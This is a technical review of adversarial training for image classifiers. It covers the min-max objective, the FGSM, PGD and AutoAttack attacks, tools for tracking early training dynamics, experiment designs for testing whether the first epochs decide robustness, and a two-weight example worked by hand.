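# Early training dynamics of adversarially trained networks, and how far the first epochs decide robustness

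## Adversarial training and the question about its first epochs

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks harder to fool. An ordinary image classifier can label a photograph correctly and then mislabel it after a change too small for a person to notice. Adversarial training makes such changes to the training images at every step and trains the network on the altered versions. The idea dates from 2014, and Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, still describe it as the de facto approach to training robust models.

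An epoch is one pass through the training data. Training runs commonly last a few hundred epochs, and some last thousands. Researchers disagree about whether the first epochs largely decide how robust the finished network will be, or whether a network can become robust later almost regardless of how its training began.

### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it. Most of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as cats and trucks. The attacker may change every colour value of every pixel, but by no more than a fixed amount ε, the perturbation budget. The usual budget is 8/255, or eight steps on a 256-step brightness scale. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, lists a network trained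 only on unmodified images (standard training) that labels 94.78% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but none of them when they are attacked within this budget.

Standard training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L(θ, x, y) small, where x is an image, y its label, and the loss a measure of how wrong the network's answer is. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside this objective:

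$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the highest loss that any perturbation δ can cause while changing no pixel value by more than ε. The outer minimum is taken over the network's weights, to make this worst-case loss as small as possible. If the inner maximum is small for an image, no permitted attack on that image can succeed. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so training relies on an approximation.

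For a linear classifier the maximum has a closed form, which is worth a look because it shows what the attacker does. With labels y of +1 or −1 and weights w, the worst perturbation is δ = −ε·y·sign(w): it moves every pixel by the full budget, against the right answer. Feng and Paudice write the resulting loss as

$$\ln\!\big(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x\,+\,\varepsilon\|w\|_1}\big)$$

This is the ordinary logistic loss with one added term, ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The term penalizes every nonzero weight, so a weight lowers the loss overall only if its pixel carries more signal than the attacker can remove.

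### Robust and non-robust features

The same paper gives a dataset of two examples with the same label, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), and an attack budget of 1/4. Standard training by gradient descent turns the weights towards the direction (2, 1), which uses both coordinates. But an attacker can push the second coordinate of the first example from 1/4 to zero, so adversarial training turns the weights towards (1, 0), which drops the second coordinate.

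The coordinate that survives is a simple example of a robust feature, which is a pattern in the input that still predicts the label under any perturbation within the budget. A non-robust feature also predicts the label on unmodified images, but a small perturbation can erase or reverse that relationship. Suppose a thousand pixels are each brighter by 2/255, on average, in pictures of cats. Together they may identify cats very well, but an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can darken them all so that they count as evidence against a cat.

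Non-robust features are real patterns in the data. They predict labels on new test images as well as on the training set, and standard training does not penalize a network for using them.

### One step of training

Each step of adversarial training consists of an attack and an update. It starts with a small batch of images and the network's current weights.

The cheapest attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss. It then moves every pixel by the full budget in the harmful direction:

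$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

For a linear classifier this is exactly the worst case. For a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes, and one long step can miss the damaging perturbations. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several shorter steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

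The projection Π moves any pixel outside the budget back to the budget's edge. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget. PGD-10 uses ten steps, and 2/255 is a typical step size.

To test whether PGD is good enough to stand in for the true maximum of the loss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find perturbations with much higher loss than those PGD finds.

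The second half of the step is ordinary training. With the altered images held fixed, the optimiser computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. The altered images are then discarded, and in the next epoch the attack starts afresh from the original images against the new weights. Each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, so training with PGD-10 takes about eleven such passes per weight update, where standard training takes one. Leaving out the attacks for part of the run would therefore save a great deal of computation, if it could be done safely.

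### Measuring robustness

The finished network's clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share of test images it still classifies correctly under a stated attack with a stated budget.

Robust accuracy has to be reported under a stated attack because a stronger attack may still succeed on images where a weaker one fails. Any measured figure is therefore only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a weak attack gives a loose bound. *SORA* (2026), a paper on low-compute adversarial training, reports a vision transformer trained on single-step attacks that scores 74.16% against FGSM but 8.22% against PGD-10. Its clean accuracy is 45.85%, so it classified the FGSM images more accurately than the originals, which suggests that something went wrong in training. A sudden collapse of this kind during training is called catastrophic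 overfitting. The gap between attacks can also be large in networks that haven't collapsed. One CIFAR-10 model in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) scores 51.31% against fifty steps of PGD and 42.43% against AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack because PGD can fail. They traced its failures to the fixed step size, which suits some networks and not others, and to the usual cross-entropy loss. When a network is almost certain of its answer, the gradient of that loss is so close to zero that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Large output scores alone can cause this. Multiplying all the scores by a thousand changes none of the network's decisions, but it can make PGD fail. Croce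 and Hein found a published defence with this problem, and dividing its scores by a constant made PGD work again.

AutoAttack runs four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all of them fail. Two are versions of PGD that start with large steps, halve them when progress stalls, and resume from the best point so far. One uses cross-entropy as its loss, and the other uses a ratio of differences between output scores, which doesn't change when all the scores are scaled together. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses repeated queries and no gradients, so hiding a network's gradients does not defend against it. None of the four needs tuning. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from recent papers and got a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but one case. The drop exceeded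 ten percentage points for 13 models and thirty for eight of those, according to the summary in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026). The robust accuracy of the original network of Mądry and colleagues fell only slightly, from the 46% they had reported to the 44.04% that RobustBench now lists.

AutoAttack also gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. One RobustBench entry scores 75.28% under standard AutoAttack and 73.10% under an attack adapted to its design. Defences that add random noise to the input need particular care, because an attacker must average over the noise to find a useful gradient. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) reports 74.32% for such a defence, and 73.00% when the attack averages over the noise. *DIGN* (Ye, Wang and Zhou, 2026)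 reports 76.11% for another, but against only two of AutoAttack's four attacks, so this figure can't be ranked with the others.

For networks without such randomness, the best CIFAR-10 robust accuracy in 2026 is 74.97% under AutoAttack, which Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) reported in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. The top entry on RobustBench reaches 73.71%. The ceiling is probably below 100%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put it near 90%, about the same as human accuracy on the attacked images.

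### Why the start might matter

Standard training uses the same images in every epoch, apart from random cropping and flipping. In adversarial training, the images change as the network learns, because an attack alters them using the current weights before each update. Training on the altered images then changes the weights that the next attack targets.

At the start of training, those weights are random. For the linear classifier, the worst perturbation is −ε·y·sign(w), so the perturbations in the first adversarial images depend on the signs of random weights, which have nothing to do with the difference between a cat and a truck. Later in training, the same formula targets whatever the classifier has come to rely on, so the classifier learns something very different from the adversarial images.

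The training data can also change abruptly near the start. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a model that has a single weight θ, a single input x = 1, and the loss log(1 + e^{θx}). With a budget of 0.6, the most harmful input is 1.6 if θ is slightly above zero and 0.4 if it is slightly below. A tiny change in θ across zero therefore moves the training input from one end of its permitted range to the other, and the slope of the loss with respect to θ jumps from 0.8 to 0.2. Because deep networks are commonly initialised with weights close to zero, the example gives a reason to suspect that their first epochs differ from later ones. It does not establish that those epochs are decisive, and deep networks are far more complicated than this model.

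### Three separate claims

Discussions of "early" robustness often run together claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that adversarial training changes the early trajectory, the path the weights take in the first epochs. To test this, researchers start two runs from the same weights, train one of them on adversarial images, and compare how the weights move. In the two-coordinate example above, the paths diverge at the second update. The first update is the same as in standard training because all the weights are zero, which leaves the attack no signs to use.

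A different claim is that robustness depends mainly on the early layers, where "early" means nearest the input rather than first in training. The natural way to test this is to replace or retrain some layers of a trained network and measure the change in robust accuracy.

The strongest claim is that the first epochs determine the final robustness. This claim is causal, and neither of the tests just described can establish it. Testing it requires an experiment that changes training only in the first epochs, keeps all later training the same, and measures robust accuracy at the end.

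Each claim could be true while the others are false. Two runs may take different paths and finish equally robust. The early layers may hold most of a network's robustness but acquire it late in training. The first epochs might determine the outcome through something not specific to any layer, such as the overall size of the weights.

### Three views of the first epochs

Some researchers think that networks learn the features robustness depends on in the first epochs, and that adversarial examples therefore have to be present from the beginning. This view is based on the idea of critical learning periods, which are periods early in training when poor data does damage that later training cannot fully repair.

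Others think a network can train on unmodified images for its first epochs and switch to adversarial ones later with little or no loss of final robustness. Those first epochs then take a fraction of the computation.

Some researchers think that strong adversarial examples at the start of training do harm, because they keep the network near its random starting weights or steer it towards a worse solution. Liu and colleagues found that large perturbation budgets make it harder for the network to leave this initial region, and they recommend starting with a small budget and raising it during training.

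## How researchers compare the early training of robust and standard networks

Researchers compare standard and adversarial runs that start from the same weights by saving copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. At each checkpoint they can compare the weights, how the outputs respond to training, and the activations of the inner layers. These measurements show what differs and when, but researchers have to change the training itself to learn whether an early difference affects the finished network.

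### Gradients, distance and sharpness

The measurements that need the least computation concern the weights. The gradient norm, ‖∇L(θ)‖, is the length of the gradient that the optimiser uses for an update. The distance from initialisation, ‖θ − θ₀‖, is the straight-line distance between the current and starting weights. Liu and colleagues recorded both, along with the share of attacked training images that the network misclassified, during the first 2,000 updates of CIFAR-10 runs with different perturbation budgets. With batches of 128 images, a common size, 2,000 updates take about five epochs.

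Researchers needed the error rate because a small gradient can mean either that the network has almost finished learning or that it is stuck on the initial plateau, the region near the starting weights where the loss barely falls. A small gradient, a short distance from the starting weights and a high error together suggest the plateau. The distance can also mislead, since weights that move far and then return look as if they had hardly moved.

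Sharpness describes how strongly the loss curves around the current weights. It is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights:

$$\lambda_{\max}\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta^2 L(\theta, x_i', y_i)\Big)$$

Here x′ᵢ is the adversarial version of image i. A network with ten million weights has a Hessian H with 10¹⁴ entries, too many to store, but software can multiply H by a vector without writing H out. Power iteration starts with a random direction v, multiplies it by H, rescales the result to length one, and repeats. Each multiplication stretches v most along the direction of greatest curvature. If the eigenvalues are 20 and 1, an equal mixture of the two directions becomes a 20:1 mixture after one multiplication and 400:1 after two. Once v has settled, vᵀHv is the eigenvalue for that direction.

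Feng and Paudice used a faster relative of this method to update v every 100 training steps, and between updates they computed vᵀHv with the old v. For any v of length one, vᵀHv is at most the largest eigenvalue, so their estimates between updates can be too low but not too high.

Sharpness matters because it limits the usable step size. On a quadratic loss, each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies the error along a direction of curvature a by 1 − ηa. With a curvature of 20, a step size of 0.09 gives a factor of −0.8 and the error shrinks, while a step size of 0.11 gives −1.2 and the error grows without limit. The error grows whenever a exceeds 2/η. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that when they trained networks on clean data, using the full dataset for every update, the sharpness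 tended to rise to 2/η and then hover there. Two runs can therefore differ in sharpness only because their step sizes differ. With the cross-entropy loss, sharpness also falls late in training because the network becomes confident. Cohen and colleagues do not claim that sharpness predicts accuracy on new data.

In adversarial training, the definition also leaves out how the adversarial examples x′ᵢ depend on the weights. The formula holds them fixed because differentiating through the attack would take too much computation. In the one-weight model from the previous section, for example, the curvature at θ = 0 is 0.64 with the input fixed at 1.6 and 0.04 with the input fixed at 0.4. Neither number reflects the jump in slope when the attacker switches between the two inputs.

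Liu and colleagues checked for such jumps separately. They moved the weights of a trained network a short way in two opposite directions and compared the perturbations that PGD found at each point. Along random directions the perturbations were nearly identical, but along the direction of greatest curvature they were much less similar. They also divided each sharpness value by the average loss at randomly chosen weights, because a larger budget may change the overall scale of the loss, which would also change the sharpness.

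### The empirical neural tangent kernel

Networks with very different weights can compute the same function, so researchers also measure how a network's outputs respond to training. For a network with one output f, the empirical neural tangent kernel, or NTK, is a table with one entry for every pair of images:

$$K(x_i,x_j)=\nabla_\theta f(x_i)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x_j)$$

The entry is large when the weight changes that raise the output for one image also raise it for the other. A small gradient step with learning rate η changes the output for image x by approximately

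$$\Delta f(x)\approx-\eta\sum_j K(x,x_j)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x_j)}$$

The kernel therefore determines how far a correction on one image carries over to others. The vector ∇f(x) acts as a list of features of the image x, often called its tangent features. In theory, these features stay fixed during training if the network is infinitely wide and the learning rate is small, but in practice they change. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025) reports such a change in a network 2,000 units wide, trained on only six points with a cross-entropy loss.

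The empirical NTK depends on the chosen images, the current weights and how the network is parameterised (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). Researchers therefore have to use the same images at every checkpoint. Loo, Hasani and colleagues used 500 training images, balanced across the classes, in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training* (2022). A network with ten outputs has a separate kernel for every pair of outputs, and they averaged the ten kernels that pair an output with itself.

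To compare two kernels, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, introduced the kernel distance:

$$S(K_1,K_2)=1-\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(K_1^\top K_2)}{\|K_1\|_F\,\|K_2\|_F}$$

The trace in the numerator multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the results. The norm ‖K‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Take two images and these two kernels:

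$$K_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad K_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Under K₁, a correction on one image leaves the other unchanged, while under K₂ half of the correction carries over to the other image. The numerator is 1 + 1 = 2, and the norms are √2 and √2.5, whose product is about 2.236, so the distance is 1 − 2/2.236, or about 0.106. Multiplying a kernel by ten doesn't change the distance, although a network with the scaled kernel would learn ten times as fast at the same learning rate.

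The effective rank measures how many directions a kernel spreads over. Its formula uses the eigenvalues λᵢ of the kernel, each divided by their sum:

$$\mathrm{erank}(K)=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j\lambda_j}$$

The eigenvalues of K₁ are 1 and 1, so each has a share of one half and the effective rank is 2. The eigenvalues of K₂ are 1.5 and 0.5, so their shares are 0.75 and 0.25 and the effective rank falls to about 1.75. With 500 images, the effective rank lies between 1 and 500. It does not measure which directions matter, so a robust and a non-robust kernel could have the same effective rank.

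Loo and colleagues also computed the mean kernel specialisation. For each class, this measures how well the kernel of that class's output lines up with the class labels, relative to the average for the kernels of all the outputs. A value of 1 means no specialisation, and with ten classes the maximum is 10.

The kernel velocity is the kernel distance between two successive checkpoints divided by the time between them, and it depends on how far apart the checkpoints are. Kernel distance is one minus a cosine, so for small changes it grows with the square of the angle between the kernels. If a kernel turns at a steady rate, doubling the gap between checkpoints quadruples the distance and doubles the velocity. Fort and colleagues spaced their checkpoints 0.4 epochs apart, while Loo and colleagues spaced theirs one epoch apart. The same steady drift would give a velocity two and a half times as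 high with the wider spacing, so velocities from the two papers can't be compared directly.

Widely spaced checkpoints can also miss rapid changes. If researchers save one checkpoint per epoch, they get only one data point for a kernel that changes mostly within the first epoch. Catastrophic overfitting can happen so quickly that only measurements every few batches show how it develops.

Researchers can compare two networks more directly by counting the test images on which their predictions differ. Accurate networks agree on most images even if their mistakes are unrelated, so Fort and colleagues divided this count by the number expected from unrelated mistakes. Two ten-class networks with 10% error each would disagree on about 18.9% of images by chance. If they disagree on half that share, the resulting distance is 0.5.

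### Comparing activations

The activations of a layer on a given image are often called the layer's representation of it. Comparing them neuron by neuron fails, because two networks can learn the same features in a different order. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the relations between images instead. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for this purpose. Let X and Y hold the activations of two layers, with one row per image and one column per neuron, after subtracting each column's mean. Then

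$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

CKA is 1 if both layers place the images in the same arrangement, up to rotation and overall scale, and 0 if the arrangements are unrelated. Reordering the neurons has no effect. Kornblith and colleagues deliberately let some invertible linear changes affect CKA, because they proved that a measure unaffected by all of them gives the same score to all full-rank representations once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are images.

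CKA is the ratio used in the kernel distance, but computed from activations instead of gradients and with the means subtracted. Subtracting the means has a large effect when there are few images. The kernels K₁ and K₂ above are 0.106 apart, but after centring they are proportional, so their alignment is exactly 1. This happens for any pair of networks when there are only two images.

The problem is milder in larger samples, but it persists. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that when the neurons far outnumber the images, CKA tends towards 1 even for unrelated random data. This affects early layers most. For CIFAR-10 images, a first layer with 64 channels has 65,536 neurons, while a researcher may compare only a few thousand images. A debiased version of CKA corrects the error.

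CKA can also miss features with low variance. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) shows that a component's contribution to the score grows with the square of its variance. Suppose two layers share one component with variance 1, and each has a second component with variance 0.1 that is unrelated to the other's. The second component carries 9% of the variance in each layer, yet the CKA is 1/1.01, or 0.99. If a network's non-robust features have low variance, two layers could differ in all of them and still have a CKA close to 1.

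Networks with similar representations don't necessarily behave similarly either. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, compared adversarially trained ImageNet networks using CKA and three other measures. As the training budget rose, the networks' representations became more similar on all four measures, but their predictions on ordinary images agreed less. On CIFAR-10, only one of the four measures showed a significant link between robustness and similarity.

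Robustness researchers often use CKA to compare one network's activations on clean images with its activations on altered versions. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) found that clean and attacked images had very different representations in standard networks and similar ones in adversarially trained networks. In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tracked this kind of comparison during training. They used only networks with standard training, and they altered the images with noise, blur and similar damage instead of attacks.

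They also used linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on the activations h of one layer while the network's own weights stay fixed:

$$\min_{W,b}\sum_i L\big(W\,h(x_i)+b,\;y_i\big)$$

The drop in the probe's accuracy from clean to altered images shows how well the label information in that layer withstands the alteration, but not whether later layers use that information. Adversarial images have to be built to fool the probe itself, because a perturbation built to fool the whole network may leave the probe's answer unchanged and make the layer look more robust than it is.

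### M-PHATE and the MNIST study

M-PHATE maps a whole training run, whereas pairwise scores compare only two checkpoints at a time. In the original method, each point on the map is a hidden unit at one epoch. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) adapts it so that each point is a test image at one epoch. The adapted method links images whose activations are similar within an epoch, and links each image to itself in other epochs. It then simulates random walks along these links and places the points in two or three dimensions, so that points whose walks spread in similar ways lie close together.

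In one study, researchers trained 48 small networks for 50 epochs each on 1,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Three networks had standard training. The other 45 each trained against one of three single-step attacks, at one of five budgets, with three random seeds for each combination. The attacks differ only in how they scale the gradient. FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget. The ℓ₂ attack scales the gradient to a fixed total length. The third attack, which the paper labels ℓ∞, scales the gradient so that only the pixel with the largest gradient moves by the full budget.

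In the maps of the training runs, the first hidden layer followed a steadier path than the second. The numerical results, however, describe networks at the end of training. For these, Ismalej and colleagues placed each image and its attacked version in a joint three-dimensional map and measured the normalised displacement:

$$d_{\mathrm{norm}}=\frac{\text{mean distance between an image and its attacked version}}{\text{median distance between two clean images}}$$

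They also computed the neighbour recovery, which is the share of attacked images whose clean original is among their ten nearest clean points. A third measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares the clean points c and the attacked points a as two clouds, using a similarity k that falls off with distance:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\overline{k(c,c')}+\overline{k(a,a')}-2\,\overline{k(c,a)}$$

The bars are averages over all pairs. The result is zero if the two clouds coincide.

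The main finding is that the defences rank differently on accuracy and geometry. When each network faced the attack it was trained on, at a budget of 16/255, the ℓ∞-trained networks lost 8.9 percentage points of accuracy, the FGSM-trained networks 18.6, and the ℓ₂-trained networks 22.0. But averaged over all three attacks, the ℓ∞-trained networks had the largest displacement (0.153) and the lowest neighbour recovery (0.55), while the FGSM-trained networks had the smallest displacement and the highest recovery.

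Most of this conflict comes from differences in attack strength. At 16/255, the average FGSM perturbation had a total length of 1.33, compared with 0.32 for the average ℓ∞ perturbation. The undefended networks lost 59.7 points under FGSM and 12.7 under the ℓ∞ attack. When all the defended networks were attacked with FGSM, those trained with FGSM lost 18.6 points, those trained with ℓ₂ lost 23.1 and those trained with ℓ∞ lost 37.8, the same order as in the geometric ranking.

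Displacement and accuracy still disagree, though less, when both are measured under the same attack. At 32/255, FGSM training cut the accuracy loss under FGSM from 85.6 points to 32.6. The ℓ∞ training achieved about a quarter of that reduction, but more than half of the corresponding reduction in displacement. The two measures can differ because an image can move a long way without crossing a decision boundary, or cross one after a short move.

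The map also distorts distances. In the original 64-dimensional activations, even the undefended networks had a neighbour recovery above 0.8 under FGSM at 16/255, higher than the 0.55 that the ℓ∞-trained networks averaged in three dimensions.

### From correlation to cause

Fort and colleagues found that in standard training, many of these measures change rapidly together in the first few epochs and then settle. Anything else that settles at about that time will correlate with all of them. If a network's kernel and its robustness both change quickly in the first ten epochs, the change in the kernel may cause the change in robustness, or the high learning rate that is usual at the start may cause both.

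They also ran an intervention. They trained a parent network for some number of epochs, copied it, and trained the copies to the end with the images in different random orders. Then they mixed the final weights w and w′ of two copies in varying proportions α and computed the error barrier:

$$\max_{\alpha\in[0,1]}R\big(\alpha w+(1-\alpha)w'\big)-\tfrac12\big(R(w)+R(w')\big)$$

R is the classification error. A barrier near zero means that the straight line between the two networks stays in a region of low error, called a basin. Copies made after two or three epochs ended up in the same basin, so by then the random order of the images no longer affected which basin the network would reach. But the experiment changes only the order, and switching from clean to adversarial images is a much larger change that could move a network out of its basin long after the third epoch. Two networks in the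 same basin could also differ in robustness, because R is the error on unmodified images.

### Switching the type of training

The direct test is to change the type of training at a chosen switch epoch. A complete comparison has four arms, or groups of runs:

| First epochs | Later epochs | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| adversarial | adversarial | R(AA) |
| standard | adversarial | R(SA) |
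| adversarial | standard | R(AS) |
| standard | standard | R(SS) |

The difference R(AA) − R(SA) measures how much adversarial examples in the first epochs improve final robustness when later training also uses them. The difference R(AS) − R(SS) measures how much early robustness survives standard training. Even if R(AS) is near zero, meaning that early robustness does not last without further adversarial training, the first epochs may still be necessary for a good R(AA). Loo and colleagues ran every arm except AS for 100 epochs, and switched the SA arm from standard to adversarial training at epoch 50.

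The arms should start from the same weights and run for the same total number of epochs. But in a 100-epoch run with a switch at epoch 10, the SA arm has 90 adversarial epochs and the AA arm has 100, so a lower R(SA) might reflect the smaller amount of adversarial training rather than its timing. An extra arm with ten standard epochs in the middle of the run can separate the two explanations. Timing matters if this arm does as well as AA while SA does worse.

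The learning rate is another source of error. Most schedules start high and drop later. If researchers restart the schedule at the switch, the SA arm gets a second period of large updates that the AA arm lacks. If they keep one schedule and switch after a drop, the later updates may be too small to undo the effects of the first epochs, which would make those epochs look more decisive than they are. Researchers can detect this by keeping one schedule and testing several switch epochs, including some before the first drop.

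The adversarial epochs in all arms need the same attack budget, number of steps and step size. Robust overfitting, the gradual loss of robust test accuracy late in adversarial training, can affect the arms unequally, so it helps to report robust accuracy at both the last epoch and the best epoch, chosen on a separate validation set.

### Freezing and rewinding layers

Because a switch changes the training of the whole network, researchers intervene on some of the layers to find out which ones matter. Yang and colleagues divide the weights into a shallow part near the input and a deep part. In their freezing method, both parts train normally up to a chosen epoch, after which only the deep part keeps training. In their rewinding method, they save the shallow weights at an early epoch, continue training the whole network, and later restore the saved weights. The shallow part then trains at a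 much lower learning rate while the deep part adapts to it.

Freezing layers can itself change a network's behavior, because a network with fewer trainable weights may fit its data less closely. Yang and colleagues therefore compared networks whose shallow layers they had frozen at early, intermediate and late stages of training. These networks have the same number of frozen weights, so a difference between them suggests that it matters when the shallow weights were learned. To show that the effect is specific to shallow layers, a study also needs runs that freeze or rewind deep layers in the same way.

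*Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training* (2024) includes a related test on ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network. The test updates only selected blocks of layers during adversarial training and compares the resulting representations using CKA.

### Linearising from a checkpoint

Early training might influence the final network through the features it has learned or through the predictions it already makes. Loo and colleagues separated these by replacing the network with a linear approximation. They trained a ResNet-18 normally for t epochs, reaching weights θ_t, and then trained this model for another 100 epochs:

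$$f_{\mathrm{lin}}(x)=f_{\theta_t}(x)+(\theta-\theta_t)^\top\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_t}(x)$$

The first term is the checkpoint's own output, which no longer changes. The second is a linear classifier on the checkpoint's tangent features, and these are frozen as well. Only the weights θ of this linear classifier are still learning. Centred training drops the first term:

$$f_{\mathrm{cen}}(x)=(\theta-\theta_t)^\top\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_t}(x)$$

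A centred model outputs zero for every image at the start, so it has the checkpoint's features but none of its predictions. The second stage used only clean images in the main experiments, so if a centred model built from an adversarially trained checkpoint is robust, the robustness must have come through the features. The test is weaker evidence about ordinary networks, because their features keep changing after epoch t and they could lose robust features that the linear model cannot.

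### Batch normalisation and weak attacks

Batch normalisation is one of two practical details that can spoil any of these experiments. It is a common type of layer that subtracts the mean of its incoming activations and divides by their standard deviation. During training it uses the mean and standard deviation of the current batch, and it keeps running averages of both for test time. Clean and adversarial images produce different averages.

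After a switch, the running averages normally adjust within a fraction of an epoch. With a common default setting, the old values account for less than 1% of the average after 50 batches. The danger is greater when researchers change weights without running images through the network, as they do when they rewind a layer or mix two sets of weights, because the averages still reflect the old weights. Researchers can correct this by recomputing the averages on training images before testing, using the same kind of images for every arm. Freezing a layer's weights doesn't freeze its averages, so the layer can keep changing unless researchers freeze both.

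For linearised models, the averages have to stay fixed because changing them changes the features. Loo and colleagues tested this with a checkpoint from ten epochs of adversarial training. With fixed averages, the centred model reached 81.73% clean accuracy and 62.09% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 4/255. When they let the averages update, these figures fell to 30.80% and 19.45%. A small kernel distance doesn't guarantee that a network still works. The model with updated averages had a kernel distance of only 0.0012 from the checkpoint, compared with 0.029 for an ordinary network trained from the same checkpoint with fixed averages, which reached 82.21% clean accuracy.

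The attack used for testing also matters. PGD was designed to fool ordinary networks, and Loo and colleagues caution that nobody has shown it to be reliable against linearised or centred ones. Some of the robustness they measured may therefore come from PGD failing to find adversarial examples that exist.

Even for ordinary networks, a change of attack can reverse a close result. Liu and colleagues retested their networks with stronger attacks, including one of the versions of PGD in AutoAttack that adjust their step size. In one pair of runs on VGG, an older type of image network, they compared a constant budget with one that rises gradually at the start. The rising budget had a lower robust error under PGD-10 (56.06% against 56.22%) but a higher one under the stronger attack (58.88% against 58.65%). Both gaps are smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so this pair is not evidence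 that either schedule is better.

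## What adversarial training changes in the first updates

A standard and an adversarial training run that start from the same weights can make an identical first update and a different second one. A classifier with two weights is enough to show this, because its worst-case perturbation has an exact formula and every step can be calculated by hand.

### Two weights worked by hand

Suppose a training example x = (1, 0.1) has label +1, the budget ε is 0.25, the step size is 1, and the weights w₁ and w₂ start at zero. An attacker can turn the second coordinate negative because it is smaller than the budget, but can't reduce the first to zero because it is four times the budget.

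The loss on a perturbed example is ln(1 + e^{−w·(x+δ)}), which grows as w·(x+δ) falls. The attacker therefore makes w·δ as low as possible. The budget limits each coordinate separately, so the attacker can treat each one alone: the lowest possible value of wᵢδᵢ is −ε|wᵢ|, at δᵢ = −ε·sign(wᵢ). Adding up the coordinates gives

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} w\cdot(x+\delta)=w\cdot x-\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|=w\cdot x-\varepsilon\|w\|_1$$

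This is where the penalty of ε times the sum of the absolute weights comes from. One step of gradient descent with step size η then changes each weight by

$$\Delta w_i=\eta\,p\,\big(x_i-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)\big),\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,w\cdot x-\varepsilon\|w\|_1}}$$

Here p is the probability the classifier assigns to the wrong label on the attacked example. Standard training is the case ε = 0.

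At the first update both weights are zero, so the attack has no signs to use. Both kinds of training have p = 0.5 and reach weights of (0.5, 0.05). At the second update, standard training has p ≈ 0.376 and adds 0.376 × (1, 0.1) to the weights. In adversarial training, the attack moves the example to (0.75, −0.15), and p is about 0.409. So w₁ rises by 0.307, while w₂ falls by 0.061 and ends just below zero.

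| Update | Standard (w₁, w₂) | Adversarial (w₁, w₂) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.500, 0.050) | (0.500, 0.050) |
| 2 | (0.876, 0.088) | (0.807, −0.011) |
| 3 | (1.168, 0.117) | (1.072, 0.113) |
| 4 | (1.404, 0.140) | (1.307, 0.066) |
| 5 | (1.599, 0.160) | (1.513, 0.024) |
| 6 | (1.765, 0.176) | (1.696, −0.012) |

Standard training keeps the weights in a ratio of ten to one, because every update is a multiple of x. Adversarial training decreases w₂ in proportion to 0.15 when it is positive and increases it in proportion to 0.35 when it is negative. These updates always push w₂ towards zero, but they can overshoot. Someone who compared the two runs only after the third update would think they had learned nearly the same classifier.

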